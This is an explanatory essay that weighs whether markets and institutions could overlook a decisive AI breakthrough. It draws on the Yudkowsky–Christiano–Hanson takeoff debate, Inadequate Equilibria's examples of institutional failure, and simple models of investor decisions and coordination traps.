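# Civilizational inadequacy and the case against trusting markets to find AI breakthroughs

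## The dispute and its terms

Civilizational inadequacy is the claim that major institutions often fail to make large improvements that they could identify. Its best-known advocate is Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, who applies it to artificial intelligence and many other fields. The question for AI is whether companies could overlook a very large, achievable advance that they would profit from, until one group finds it and pulls far ahead. Yudkowsky thinks they could. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and the economist Robin Hanson think this is unlikely. Christiano argues that when many capable people compete for a gain, somebody usually gets a smaller version of it first, so powerful AI should come after slightly weaker AI that already makes money.

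### Takeoff, continuous progress and jumps

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level usefulness to far beyond it. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology for clues about AI, defines it more loosely as AI's growth from a small source of influence in the world to an overwhelming one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by duration, with slow ones lasting decades or centuries, moderate ones months or years, and fast ones minutes to days. Most of the later dispute is about the shape of AI progress during takeoff more than its duration.

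Progress is continuous when each advance follows slightly weaker systems with slightly smaller effects, so that trends roughly hold. For example, a new audio player can spread to many computers soon after its release, but on each of them it replaces a player that was only a little worse. A jump is an advance that immediately puts a measure several years ahead of its earlier trend. Ships, for instance, had been getting gradually faster for a long time when the first aircraft to cross the Atlantic nonstop beat the fastest of them by a wide margin.

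AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a jump by how many years of progress at the old rate would have produced the same improvement. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work.) By that measure, the ratings of chess programs jumped by a little over five years in 2007. The method requires judgment about how to extend the old trend. It also excludes measures that start from zero. For example, the first Xootr scooter raised the number of Xootr scooters from zero to one, which would count as infinitely many years of progress even though the change is uninteresting.

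The choice of measure matters a good deal because Yudkowsky's standing complaint is that people can nearly always find, after the fact, some quantity that rose smoothly. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (Scott Alexander, 2022) illustrates this with an imaginary AI whose effective IQ triples every year, though people can measure it only vaguely. When its IQ goes from 5 to 15, the only sign is a paper in a minor journal about improvement on some benchmark, but the same tripling from 66 to 200 makes society unrecognizable.

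### The four-year doubling test

To avoid choosing an AI benchmark, Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, defines takeoff speed by the growth of the world economy. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. He also gives a version with an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. By Alexander's figure, world output now doubles about every 25 years, or grows a little under 3 percent a year. Doubling in four years takes about 19 percent growth a year, and doubling in one year takes 100 percent. Even a slow takeoff would therefore include several years of growth far above today's rate before output doubled in a single year.

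Suppose growth runs at 10, 15, 25 and 30 percent in successive years, and only later reaches 100 percent. Output slightly more than doubles over the first four years, so the takeoff counts as slow. Suppose instead that growth stays at 3 percent until the year in which output doubles. Then every four-year period in which output doubles includes that year, so the takeoff counts as fast. The four-year interval has to be complete before the one-year doubling because any one-year doubling also falls within a longer period over which output doubled, and without this condition every takeoff would count as slow.

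Christiano knew that "slow" was an odd name for a view on which AI matters earlier. His reasoning is easiest to follow by comparing two histories in which superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability at nearly everything, arrives on the same date. In the slow history, weaker systems have been remaking the economy for years by then, whereas in the fast one they have done rather little and nearly all of the change comes at the end. AI therefore has its large effects sooner in the slow history, and "slow" refers only to the more gradual change.

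Yudkowsky thought this disingenuous. In his September 2021 chat with Christiano, he objected that the two sides don't agree on when superintelligence will arrive. People who expect a slow takeoff usually expect superintelligence later too, so they forecast AI's large effects at later calendar dates than he does. Both descriptions seem correct, given what each man holds fixed, but they have confused many readers. Raemon (2024), in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, reports having long taken "slow takeoff" to mean one that takes more calendar time, and proposes "smooth" and "sharp" as replacements. On this argument, a smooth takeoff might well finish sooner, since AI would be speeding up AI research throughout.

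Continuous progress can still be very quick. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* reserves "discontinuous" for a switch to a new mode of growth, and notes that a single hyperbolic curve, one whose growth rate keeps rising, can be fast without such a switch. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* summarizes the researcher Tom Davidson's model of such a path, in which AI would go from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and would become significantly superhuman within another year. The essay compares this path to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep.

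Yudkowsky also objects to using world output at all. He expects output to stay near its trend until the world ends, largely because regulation and slow adoption will keep intermediate AI from showing up in the figures. If the law forbids AI to build houses, its ability to build them will add little to growth. This is a serious problem for using the test to settle the present question. The world could fail the test even if nobody had overlooked anything, because everyone could know what the technology can do while rules hold it back, and something much more powerful could arrive before the rules change. Christiano allowed for a similar case in the same chat. He thought a sudden takeoff very likely if people refuse to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day become willing.

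### From 2008 to 2021

The dispute began in November 2008 on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued over whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own capabilities very quickly, an event they nicknamed "foom". Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, that plans to use its tools to improve its tools, keeping the main improvements to itself until it can suddenly dominate most industries. The closest real example he could find was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who understood by 1962 how computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed the public the mouse for the first time, along with hypertext and video conferencing, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson concluded that effective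 tools need thousands of small insights, which usually build up across a large community, as well as the few key ones that a small team might have. Yudkowsky thought the outcome depended mostly on how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of improvement, and he believed this largely explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not.

Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria* followed in 2017. MIRI's *Announcing "Inadequate Equilibria"* presents it as generalizing the idea of an efficient market, in which a smart person should doubt that they can spot a mispriced stock. The book considers when the same doubt applies to other things, such as a new medical treatment or a better social network. It also argues against what Yudkowsky calls modest epistemology, the view that one should almost always defer to experts or to the average opinion. The announcement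 makes clear that the book isn't about AI, but MIRI valued it for explaining background models that its staff use to judge how promising a project or strategy is.

Christiano published "Takeoff speeds" in February 2018. Hanson had expected AI to begin with uploaded human brains, an idea that machine learning has since made outdated, and Christiano rebuilt the case for continuous progress without it. He argued from competition and earlier profit, because anyone who could raise money for a world-changing system could have raised less, somewhat sooner, for one nearly as valuable. However, Alexander reports that Christiano gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

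On September 14, 2021, an exasperated Yudkowsky went through "Takeoff speeds" section by section on a chat server, then argued with Christiano past midnight. The next day he used the thesis of his book to argue against the essay. He wrote that Christiano's hypotheses describe a world without secrets, in the investor Peter Thiel's sense of important things that can be known but that few people know or believe. In such a world, he wrote, investors would have had mRNA vaccine factories ready on the first day of Covid-19, because somebody would already have worked out how much the factories would earn. "But we don't live there," he wrote. The transcript was published that November as part of a series. MIRI's list of the conversations also includes sessions with Carl Shulman, who had contributed guest posts in 2008, and with the forecaster Ajeya Cotra.

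### What hangs on the answer

If progress is continuous, people will probably see that something enormous is under way before it becomes dangerous. They can test systems slightly below human level and involve governments. The drawback, according to Alexander, is that nobody is in charge, and the outcome depends on the usual messy competition among companies and states. If the decisive advance comes as a jump, most people may still think transformative AI is thirty years away in the week it arrives. Any method for keeping such a system safe would have to be developed beforehand, without trials on anything similar, and the first group to build the system might control what happens next. Alexander concludes that the slower the takeoff one expects, the less one should work on getting every technical detail right in advance, and the more on being able to steer governments and companies.

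Yudkowsky doubts that a warning would do much good. Christiano had supposed that everyone will probably be alarmed by the time incredibly powerful AI arrives. Yudkowsky responded with the example of Covid-19, during which rich countries stopped hurrying to build vaccine factories once they had most of what they needed for themselves. The value of advance notice depends on how institutions use it, so the dispute over civilizational inadequacy still matters even if AI progress is perfectly smooth.

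The prospect of one developer in control depends more heavily on a sudden jump in progress. AI Impacts holds that a party could arguably gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to dominate everyone else, only through some large discontinuity. Smaller leads are common without one. Yudkowsky gives the example of the chipmaker TSMC, which had an advantage over rivals that were investing billions. But that lead fell far short of control over the world, and TSMC gained it in an industry that Yudkowsky himself treats as a model of steady progress.

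### Three claims that come apart

The argument for a hidden and decisive advance in AI treats as one three claims that need separate evidence. The first is that institutions miss large, knowable improvements. The second is that they miss advances in AI in particular. The third is that a missed advance, once found, produces a sudden jump in progress. The scenario in which one group pulls far ahead with an idea everyone else overlooked requires all three, so it can be no more probable than the least probable of them.

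Institutions could do badly in general and still do well at AI. The missing vaccine factories are evidence about governments and about investors who had reason to fear price ceilings, whereas a company that finds a better way to train its models probably faces fewer obstacles to profiting from it. *Inadequate Equilibria* isn't about AI, so it can't show that institutions fail there too, and Yudkowsky accepts that this leaves a gap in the argument. He can imagine that the first path to AGI lies in the direction the industry is already rushing, though he thinks this would fit the history of technology he knows a little less well. He also thinks that anyone who claims to know this in advance needs to explain how.

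Firms can also miss an advance in AI without a jump following. Engelbart had something close to a secret for years, and the world adopted it piecemeal as other people supplied the rest. A commenter on the Yudkowsky and Christiano transcript argues that Christiano's view excludes only a single big secret that would unlock both 30 percent annual growth and engineering on the scale of a star. The view allows any number of medium-sized secrets, worth perhaps a billion dollars each, that different firms discover at different times. In that world, companies constantly overlook valuable ideas and the trend still holds.

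A jump also does not require anyone to have missed anything. Yudkowsky expects abrupt and fatal behavior even if the whole industry is working on the right path, because a process that feeds on its own output can have a threshold. He compares it to a nuclear pile, where the multiplication factor is the average number of new fissions that each fission sets off. The chain reaction dies away at a factor of 0.999 and grows at 1.001. Physicists could watch the factor rise slowly toward one, and the output would still change abruptly when it passed one.

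## When a large opportunity can stay untaken

Anyone who claims to have found a large gain has to explain why nobody else has already taken it. Alexander's *Book Review* (2017), a review of *Inadequate Equilibria*, illustrates this with a $20 bill. A bill on a sidewalk may be real, but if one has been lying on the floor of Grand Central Station for a week, something is wrong, because thousands of people would have had to walk past it. In the book, Yudkowsky accepts this reasoning for some kinds of gain but not others, and he uses the notions of efficiency, inexploitability and adequacy to sort them.

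### Efficient prices

A market is efficient when an outsider can't predictably improve on its prices. Yudkowsky's example is Microsoft's share price. Nothing an ordinary person could know would show that it is too low or too high. Alexander explains why with a story about an uncle who buys Google shares because he has heard about its self-driving cars. If the shares were obviously cheap, Wall Street banks would have noticed before he did, and they have enough money to keep buying until the price is right.

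An efficient price can still move sharply. Suppose a share has a 30 percent chance of rising by $10, a 20 percent chance of falling by $15, and otherwise stays the same. The average change is 0.3 × $10 − 0.2 × $15, which is zero, so a buyer who knows these odds still expects no profit. (Strictly, economists allow for a positive average return as payment for bearing risk, and call the price efficient if nobody can predict a return above that.) Efficiency also depends on the observer, since a company insider might well beat a price that the uncle can't. Investors could therefore price AI companies efficiently and still be surprised by a breakthrough, as long as nobody could have predicted it from public information.

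### Wrong prices that nobody can profit from

An error is exploitable if someone who notices it can profit by acting on it. Some errors are easy to notice but hard to exploit, and Yudkowsky's main example is overpriced houses. Investors who think a share is overpriced can sell it short, which means borrowing it and selling it, hoping to buy it back later at a lower price. Their selling pushes the price down. Investors can't short an individual house, so they can't correct its price this way.

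Yudkowsky imagines a town called Boomville where 10,000 houses are for sale. 20,000 fools believe that prices can only rise, while 10,000 sensible hedge fund managers expect the local shale-oil business to collapse. The managers can refuse to buy, but they can't bet against the houses, so the fools bid against one another until half of them give up. The price is too high and will predictably fall, but only people who already own a house there can profit from knowing this, by selling it.

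A pricing error often persists because of the same obstacle that stops people from profiting from it. During the 2016 US presidential election, the prediction market PredictIt put Hillary Clinton's chance of winning at 60 percent, while the larger market BetFair put it at 80 percent. In principle, a trader could have paid 60 cents for a Clinton contract on PredictIt and 20 cents for a Trump contract on BetFair, then collected a dollar whichever of them won. But PredictIt took 10 percent of profits and 5 percent of withdrawals, and it limited each bet to $850. US law also kept Americans out of BetFair. Yudkowsky looked into buying the cheap Clinton contracts and estimated that he would gain little more than $30 after taxes. He thinks it makes no sense to complain that the fees kept him from free money, because without the fees and limits other traders would already have closed the gap.

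The housing example gives only limited support to the idea of a hidden AI breakthrough, because a lack of short selling lets things stay overpriced, whereas a neglected breakthrough would be underpriced. Yudkowsky says that any of a hundred thousand investors could snap up a house on sale for much less than its future value. Alexander similarly says that one foolish investor is enough to overfund a bad startup, however many sensible ones stay away. By the same logic, one perceptive investor is enough to fund a good idea that all the others dismiss. Some obstacle other than the lack of short sellers has to explain why a good idea goes unfunded.

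### Inadequate systems

A system is adequate when it has already made the large, cheap improvements available toward a goal people say they have. Yudkowsky defines adequacy relative to a rate, so part of society is adequate at saving 10,000 lives for $100,000, for instance, if people there have already taken every obvious measure that would save that many lives for that amount.

Medicine often fails such tests. For years Yudkowsky's standard example was infection from central lines, the tubes that hospitals place in patients' large veins. In a passage that Alexander quotes, he says that these infections killed 60,000 Americans a year and infected another 200,000, at an average treatment cost of $50,000, or about $10 billion a year for treatment alone. Yet a five-item checklist, which included washing one's hands before touching the line, was enough to cut infections by half or more. By 2015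 hospitals had begun to adopt such precautions more widely, and infections had fallen by 43 percent. But for many years before then, an outsider who knew about the checklist had no obvious way to earn even a small part of the savings.

Such waste can persist despite intense competition, because people may be competing for something else. Yudkowsky shows this with a simplified model of academic research in which every project needs one researcher and one funder. Researchers want citations, and funders want prestige. Somebody will take up any visible project that yields two citations per day of work, but a project that would save many lives and bring few citations and little prestige gets neither a researcher nor a funder. If the researchers alone had the wrong aims, a single altruist among them could take the best neglected project to a willing funder. When both groups have other aims, an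 altruist in either group can't find a partner in the other.

Yudkowsky describes this as an equilibrium with no free energy, meaning no reward that someone could easily collect. A newcomer with a better treatment still has to compete for journal space and grants against people who have built their careers around winning them, and having the better treatment doesn't help much in that competition. This is a toy model, and Yudkowsky assumes the prestige motive for the sake of argument, though one commenter complained that he later writes as if he had established it.

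An opportunity can be worth taking for its direct benefit even when it is unlikely to bring money or fame. Yudkowsky's wife had a winter depression that the standard treatment, half an hour a day in front of a bright lightbox, didn't relieve. He found no record of anyone having tried much more light, so he strung up about 130 LED bulbs around their apartment, and her depression mostly lifted. By his rough estimate, such lighting might help 9 million Americans at about $1,000 each. He still didn't expect to get rich or famous from it, because he thought something in the system had probably kept researchers from looking.

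The case is weak evidence about medicine in general. It involves one patient and no control group, and Yudkowsky acknowledged that he cherry-picked it. Commenters said that other people had thought of using more light before him, and that at least one had tried it and written about it. If so, discovering the treatment was the easier part, and the failure was more in not testing it properly or spreading the news.

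Yudkowsky's largest example was the Bank of Japan. He thought its tight monetary policy was costing the country trillions of dollars in growth. Investors apparently agreed, since Japanese asset prices shot up when they learned that the bank would create more money. But only the bank could change the policy, and nobody could collect the trillions by being right about it. Yudkowsky reported that real output had been falling and then grew by 2.3 percent immediately after the change. Matthew Barnett disputes this in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*. According to the official figures he consulted, real output had not been falling before 2013, apart from the Great Recession, and he could see no clear change in the trend afterwards. Although Barnett doesn't think the bank was wrong to print more money, his correction means that one of the book's two main cases of an outsider beating the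 experts is plausible but unproven.

### One backer's decision

A simple condition brings together what a potential backer has to weigh. The numbers that follow are only an illustration. Let p be the chance that a project succeeds and V its total value to everyone if it does. Let s be the capture share, the fraction of that value that the developer keeps, and let C be the cost. A backer who cares only about average profit goes ahead if

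p × s × V > C.

A project might cost $5 million and have a 2 percent chance of creating $10 billion in value, for an expected value of $200 million. A developer who would keep 10 percent of the value expects $20 million and goes ahead, but one who would keep only 1 percent expects $2 million, less than the cost, and leaves the project alone. The developer needs to keep 2.5 percent to break even on average. Society would gain an average of $195 million after costs whichever developer did the project, so an observer could be right that leaving it undone is a waste and still lose money by trying to fix it.

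The chance of success in this condition is the backer's own estimate. With a capture share of 10 percent, the same developer would refuse if they thought the chance was below 0.5 percent, even if it was really 2 percent. An idea can therefore go unfunded because its developer would keep too little of the value, or because nobody thinks it is likely enough to succeed.

For very large gains that are cheap to pursue, lack of faith is a more plausible explanation than a low capture share. Suppose the value is $1 trillion and the cost is still $5 million. A developer who would keep only 1 percent of the value should go ahead if the chance of success is above 0.05 percent. Someone who thinks that a decisive advance in AI is being neglected therefore has to believe that almost no potential backer gives it even that small a chance, or that the attempt would cost far more. (At $5 billion, the same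 developer would need a chance above 50 percent.) A backer might also see the opportunity but be unable to raise the money, or be unwilling to risk the embarrassment of failure.

### How many people have to miss it

Since one willing backer is enough, much depends on how many there are. Suppose that N backers could pay for an idea, and that each has a chance q of trying it in any given year. If all their decisions are independent, the chance that the idea stays untried for T years is

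(1 − q)^(NT),

because it takes N × T separate refusals. With q at 2 percent and T at five years, five backers leave the idea untried with a probability of about 60 percent. With 200 backers the probability is about 2 in a billion.

The second figure is far too small to believe because it assumes a thousand independent refusals. A backer who turned the idea down last year will probably do so again for the same reasons. If each of the 200 decides once and never reconsiders, the chance of neglect rises to about 2 percent. If they all follow the judgment of the same five experts, the effective N is five and the chance returns to 60 percent. Or suppose there is a 30 percent chance that the whole field shares some reason for dismissing the idea. Then the chance of neglect is at least 30 percent, and adding a thousand more backers who share that reason doesn't lower it.

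Much of the dispute between Christiano and Yudkowsky is about how independently AI researchers and investors think. Christiano's argument depends on many capable people looking for profit in sufficiently different ways. Yudkowsky can accept that AI has plenty of researchers and investors and still expect them to miss something important, because they have learned the same opinions from one another.

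Professional sport offers some evidence that shared opinions can leave an opportunity untaken. A commenter on *Book Review* relayed an explanation from Steven Miller, who studies sports statistics, of why teams neglect better statistics despite competing so hard. Miller mainly attributed this to the fact that nobody gets blamed for following conventional wisdom. But he also described a soccer club owner who promised to stand by his manager if the manager ignored conventional wisdom, and who still couldn't get the team to change. Another commenter replied that the manager may have thought the owner's ideas were worse, and that people in soccer don't even agree on what the conventional wisdom is. It is hard for an outsider to tell whether people in a field all share the same opinion or disagree but reject an idea for different reasons.

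The card game Magic: The Gathering is closer to the case of many independent backers. By one player's estimate, perhaps ten thousand people play its Modern format seriously, and thoroughly testing a new deck takes a few hundred dollars and a few dozen hours. A strong new deck appears every couple of months but almost never centers on cards more than a year old, which suggests players quickly use up the good ideas in older cards. A serious test of an AI idea can cost vastly more, so fewer people can run one.

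Someone may also try an idea and fail. If the chance of success is 2 percent, 49 attempts in 50 fail, and a well-known failure may persuade everyone else that the idea is hopeless. On the other hand, some people go ahead even when they should expect to lose money. One commenter on Yudkowsky's chapter argued that founding a startup has become so romantic that people would try it with a 1 percent chance of success, and gave SpaceX, which came very close to bankruptcy, as an example of such a gamble paying off. Admiration for successful founders raises q for the ideas that cautious investors avoid.

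### Objections to the scheme

The word "inadequate" needs a standard of comparison. In Yudkowsky's more careful definition, a system is inadequate if something systemic stops its members from turning one thing into another, such as research hours into treatments, at a better rate that is possible and that many of them want. A commenter objected that any civilization looks inadequate beside an imaginary one whose people have 40 more IQ points. By that standard, ours had already failed by not building AGI by the 1200s. The same commenter defended Japan's decision to make its central bank independent. Independence may be a wise policy even though the bank will sometimes misuse it, so a mistake by the bank doesn't prove that the country's institutions are poor.

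Another commenter suggested keeping the word for failures that people could reasonably fix. This restriction is sensible, but it requires a critic to show that a fix exists and has smaller downsides than the failure. For a missed idea in AI, a fair test is whether people could have recognized its promise from the evidence they had at the time. Its later success isn't enough to show that they could.

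In *Why Be Contrarian?*, Hanson praises Yudkowsky's account of broken institutions, though he notes that economists already describe such problems as agency costs and market failures. His main complaint is that the account doesn't justify Yudkowsky's confidence in choosing between experts who disagree, so he calls the work "really two separate books". For example, a driver with a GPS can often do better than the official road signs, which may send traffic the wrong way to placate local residents. That gives no reason to think the driver could settle a dispute between two traffic engineers.

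His point also applies to AI. Someone who knows that a field neglects good ideas still doesn't know which of its neglected ideas are good, and most of them may be neglected because they are bad. Hanson also finds it telling that Yudkowsky expects MIRI to do better than academia, since MIRI can't act alone as the driver does and has to work through social institutions too. Yudkowsky answers that MIRI relies on individual donations and organized itself to avoid academia's bad incentives.

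The computer scientist Scott Aaronson doubts that most failures need such an elaborate explanation. In his *Review of "Inadequate Equilibria," by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he says that about two-thirds of his own struggles with bureaucracies came down to one person who could have solved the problem without making anyone worse off but chose not to. A commenter on Alexander's review answered that stupidity can't be the whole explanation, because competition would normally replace such a person unless something shielded the institution from it. This seems right where many firms are free to act, since one obstinate manager removes only one potential backer, but one obstinate official can be enough to stop everyone when they all need permission from the same office.

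The scheme is also easy to abuse. Yudkowsky warns in *Living in an Inadequate World* that sloppy thinkers will find inadequacy everywhere and end up dismissing physicists' knowledge of the Higgs boson as the product of a broken academic system. A 2017 review on the blog Bayesian Investor, also titled *Inadequate Equilibria*, argues that somebody would probably have fixed these problems if the average voter could easily see how, so people who claim to see a solution need decent evidence that they are better than average at the relevant skills. Alexander grants that Yudkowsky's readers may well be unusually rational, but compares his advice to a book that tells readers to buy lots of stocks because they are great at investing, and is sent only to Warren Buffett.

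### Questions to ask of a neglected gain

Examining a particular supposed gain is more useful than arguing about whether civilization is adequate. Alexander imagines a city full of rich people who love Thai food, with skilled Thai chefs and cheap ingredients, but no Thai restaurant. Any entrepreneur passing through could see the opportunity. Many people could pay to open a restaurant, since it doesn't cost much by the standards of business, and the owner would keep enough of the reward to get rich. The remaining question is who could stop them, and Alexander's first guess is that the city government has banned Thai restaurants.

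The answers are less obvious for a supposed breakthrough in AI. The number of people who could see it depends on how many know enough to recognize the idea, and on how many of those form their opinions independently. The number who could pay for it depends on how much computing power a convincing test needs. How much of the reward the developer would keep depends largely on how soon rivals could copy the method. A manager or a regulator might be able to stop someone from pursuing the idea, but a manager's refusal matters much less if the researcher can take it to another company.

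## How institutions come to miss large opportunities

Yudkowsky sorts the reasons institutions fail into three groups. Sometimes decision-makers would gain little, or even lose, from making the right decision. Sometimes somebody knows the right answer but can't convince the decision-makers. And sometimes everyone would gain by changing together, but nobody would gain by changing alone. He admits the sorting is somewhat arbitrary, and he fits ordinary cognitive bias into the second group by what he calls a sleight of hand. Thiel adds a cultural reason, which is that people stop looking once they assume somebody must already have found anything worth finding.

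### Decision-makers with little to gain

The board of the Bank of Japan decides how much money the Bank creates, but its members don't earn more when the economy grows. According to *Book Review*, they care mostly about their standing among other central bankers, who tend to regard tight money as responsible and loose money as reckless. The review illustrates the effect with invented scores. A banker gets 10 points if the economy booms, whatever the policy. If it collapses, the banker gets 0 points for keeping money tight but loses 10 for loosening it.

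Suppose the economy has a 40 percent chance of booming under tight money, so a banker who keeps money tight expects 4 points. Loose money would need a 70 percent chance of a boom to match that, since 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 is also 4. If the real chance of a boom under loose money is 65 percent, the country would be much better off with loose money, but a banker who follows these scores still keeps money tight.

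Nobody can open a rival to the Bank of Japan, so the correction to its policy had to come through politics. Earlier governments had pressed the Bank to create more money, and it had refused. Shinzo Abe then made monetary policy part of his election campaign, and in 2013 a new governor, Haruhiko Kuroda, set out to double the amount of money the Bank had created.

Several eminent economists had criticized the old policy, including Ben Bernanke, who later ran the US Federal Reserve. A commenter on Yudkowsky's chapter thought the Bank of Japan's record was better than critics claimed. Between 1992 and 2007, Japan's output per working-age adult grew by 1.4 percent a year, against 2.0 percent in the United States, and Japanese unemployment never rose above 5.6 percent. The Bank also had few precedents for managing an economy with a shrinking workforce, and a central bank that keeps changing its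 methods may lose credibility.

The results since 2013 are mixed. Alexander wrote that the economy improved instantly, but the official figures that Barnett consulted show no sudden improvement. Kuroda wanted to raise inflation to 2 percent in about two years, but it stayed mostly below that until 2022, when prices were rising around the world. In a December 2024 review of its policies, the Bank concluded that the easing had helped the economy but had raised inflation expectations less than it first hoped. Economists who wanted looser money were therefore probably right about the direction, but the evidence for trillions of dollars in lost growth is much weaker.

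The case is also weaker evidence for bad incentives than it seems. Kuroda's personal rewards were much like his predecessor's, yet he chose the opposite policy. The prime minister's support surely helped, but Kuroda also believed in the policy. The earlier governors may have chosen their policy simply because they thought it was right.

Anesthesia is a clearer example. By the 1950s, between 1 and 10 patients in 10,000 died from it, and the rate hardly changed for more than two decades despite extensive research. In the mid-1980s the American Society of Anesthesiologists issued standards for safe practice. Patients often sued anesthetists after a bad outcome, and anesthetists who hadn't followed the standards were much more likely to lose. The death rate is now less than a hundredth of what it was. A 1978 article had already encouraged doctors to treat accidents as failures of procedure, so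 new thinking contributed too, but lack of information can't have been the main obstacle.

Hospitals' use of the central-line checklist grew in a similar way. Shulman points out that the Affordable Care Act tied hospitals' federal payments to reducing central-line infections, and Yudkowsky accepts that this probably helped. In both cases, people knew what to do for years but did much more of it once they stood to lose something by not doing it.

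### Experts who can't prove that they are right

Economists call Yudkowsky's second cause a lemons problem, after the slang for a bad used car. Buyers who would pay $10,000 for a sound car might offer only $8,000 if they can't tell whether it's a lemon. Some owners of sound cars then refuse to sell, so the share of lemons on the market rises, and buyers lower their offers again. Honest sellers can't stop this by saying their cars are fine, because dishonest sellers would say the same.

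In financial markets, people who know better can act on their knowledge without persuading anyone, and being right gives them more money to act with. Alexander imagines a law that bars anyone from investing more than $1,000. The best analysts would soon reach the limit. They could sell their advice instead, but so would frauds, and customers would have trouble telling them apart. A share could then stay underpriced forever, even if several people knew it.

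Yudkowsky thinks medicine often works like this, and his main example is the feeding of infants whose bowels are too short to absorb food. About a thousand such babies are born in the United States each year. Many need to be fed through a vein, and from 1961 the fat in the American formula came from soybean oil. About two-thirds of the babies developed liver disease. Doctors at Boston Children's Hospital gave 42 babies who already had liver damage a fish-oil product called Omegaven instead. Three of them died and one needed a liver transplant, compared with 12 deaths and 6 transplants among 49 babies who stayed on soybean oil.

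In 2012 Boston Children's was still the only American hospital that could provide the fish-oil formula, and selling it across state lines was illegal. Some parents drove for hours every month to fetch it. By 2016 a doctor could apply for a special permit, but only after a baby's liver was already damaged.

The decision lay with doctors and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A doctor who used an unapproved formula without permission could lose their job, while FDA officials gained nothing by hurrying. Parents had every reason to press for change, but Alexander guesses that only a hundred of perhaps 10,000 affected families could have done so effectively. A tenth might look for information themselves, and a tenth of those might manage to tell the true warning from the false ones. A company could hardly step in either, because it would have had to pay for approval to sell to about a thousand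 new patients a year. When the only American manufacturer with permission to supply the fat left the market, some patients received none for a year or two, until the FDA allowed imports from Europe.

In July 2018, less than a year after Yudkowsky's book came out, the FDA approved Omegaven for children whose liver disease was caused by intravenous feeding. That supports his view that the treatment was worth adopting, but some of the surrounding claims were too strong. Alexander wrote that with the right formula the death rate disappears, though 3 of the 42 babies died. The Boston doctors also hadn't assigned babies to the two oils at random. Yudkowsky attributed the harm to soybean oil's excess of omega-6 fats over omega-3 fats, but the approved label says nobody has shown that this ratio explains the benefit or that Omegaven prevents the disease. An official who asked for better evidence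 had a reasonable point, even while babies were dying in the meantime.

Part of the system worked in the Omegaven case. Specialists at a leading hospital found the treatment, tried it and published the results. The long delay was in getting permission to use it elsewhere. AI companies have mostly not needed permission to try new training methods, so the case is a poor guide to how they would treat a promising one.

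### Arrangements nobody can leave alone

In a Nash equilibrium, each person is making their best choice given what everyone else is doing, but the result can still be bad for all of them. Yudkowsky's example is Craigslist, a crude classified-ads website where users can't rate one another. If a better site opened, neither buyers nor sellers would go there unless the other group was already there.

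Suppose people value a site in proportion to the share of others who use it, and a new site is 20 percent better than the old one for the same number of users. If a share x has moved, the new site is worth 1.2x to the next person and the old one is worth 1 − x. That person gains by moving only when 1.2x is greater than 1 − x, or when x is above about 45 percent. Below that share, each person has good reason to stay. A newcomer can get around the problem by winning over one small group whose members mostly deal with each other, and Craigslist itself began by concentrating on San Francisco.

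Academic journals keep their position in the same way. Hiring committees give the most weight to prestigious journals because the best papers appear there, and researchers send their best papers there because hiring committees do this. An editor who required an independent replication for every discovery would drive good authors to competing journals. Editors have occasionally resigned as a group to found a replacement for an overpriced journal, but this takes a lot of coordination.

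A field can escape such an arrangement, though. Shulman describes how geneticists used to publish many small studies linking particular genes to disorders such as schizophrenia, links that later held up no better than chance. Despite the usual pressure to publish, the field then adopted a far stricter standard of evidence, a significance threshold of 5 in 100 million. Results from very large studies that meet it replicate reliably.

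Venture capital matters more for AI, since an outsider with a strange idea would go there for money. A startup usually needs several rounds of funding before it makes a profit, and it dies if it can't raise the next one. Yudkowsky imagines a conventional belief among investors that only red-haired founders succeed. An early investor who knows better still has to consider whether later investors will fund a blonde founder. All of them may think the belief is nonsense but go along with it because they expect the others to. Some venture capitalists have told Yudkowsky that this describes their industry, while others blame different things.

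Suppose a company needs three more funding rounds and has only a 50 percent chance of raising each one because of its founder's hair. Its chance of raising all three is one in eight, even before accounting for the risk that the product doesn't work. One willing backer is therefore enough only if that backer can fund the company until it earns money or has something impressive to show. Someone with a $5 million idea can often find such a backer, but a $5 billion idea usually needs the agreement of many people, each of whom is watching the others.

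### The belief that nothing is left to find

In each of these cases somebody recognizes the opportunity, but Thiel complains in *Zero to One* (2014), a book on startups written with Blake Masters, that people have stopped looking. He gives four reasons. Schools teach students to advance in small steps and reward them for doing exactly what is on the test. People are afraid of being wrong when nobody else agrees with them. Elites are comfortable enough to live off what earlier generations discovered. And in a world of billions of people, anyone with a new idea is tempted to think that somebody cleverer would already have found it.

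The last reason is the $20 bill argument applied out of habit. The argument is sound as long as plenty of other people are searching, but if everyone relies on it, nobody searches and it stops being true. Thiel offers little evidence that belief in secrets has declined, and he made his fortune by investing in founders who believed in them, so he has met an unusual sample of people. His claim is best taken as a warning about what could happen in a field where nearly everyone learned from the same teachers.

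When Yudkowsky thought of lighting his house with 130 bulbs as a medical treatment, he decided to spend about $600 to find out whether it worked. He had been tempted to assume it wouldn't, because otherwise some researcher would surely have tried it and doctors would recommend it. But he decided that medical research wasn't reliable enough to justify that inference.

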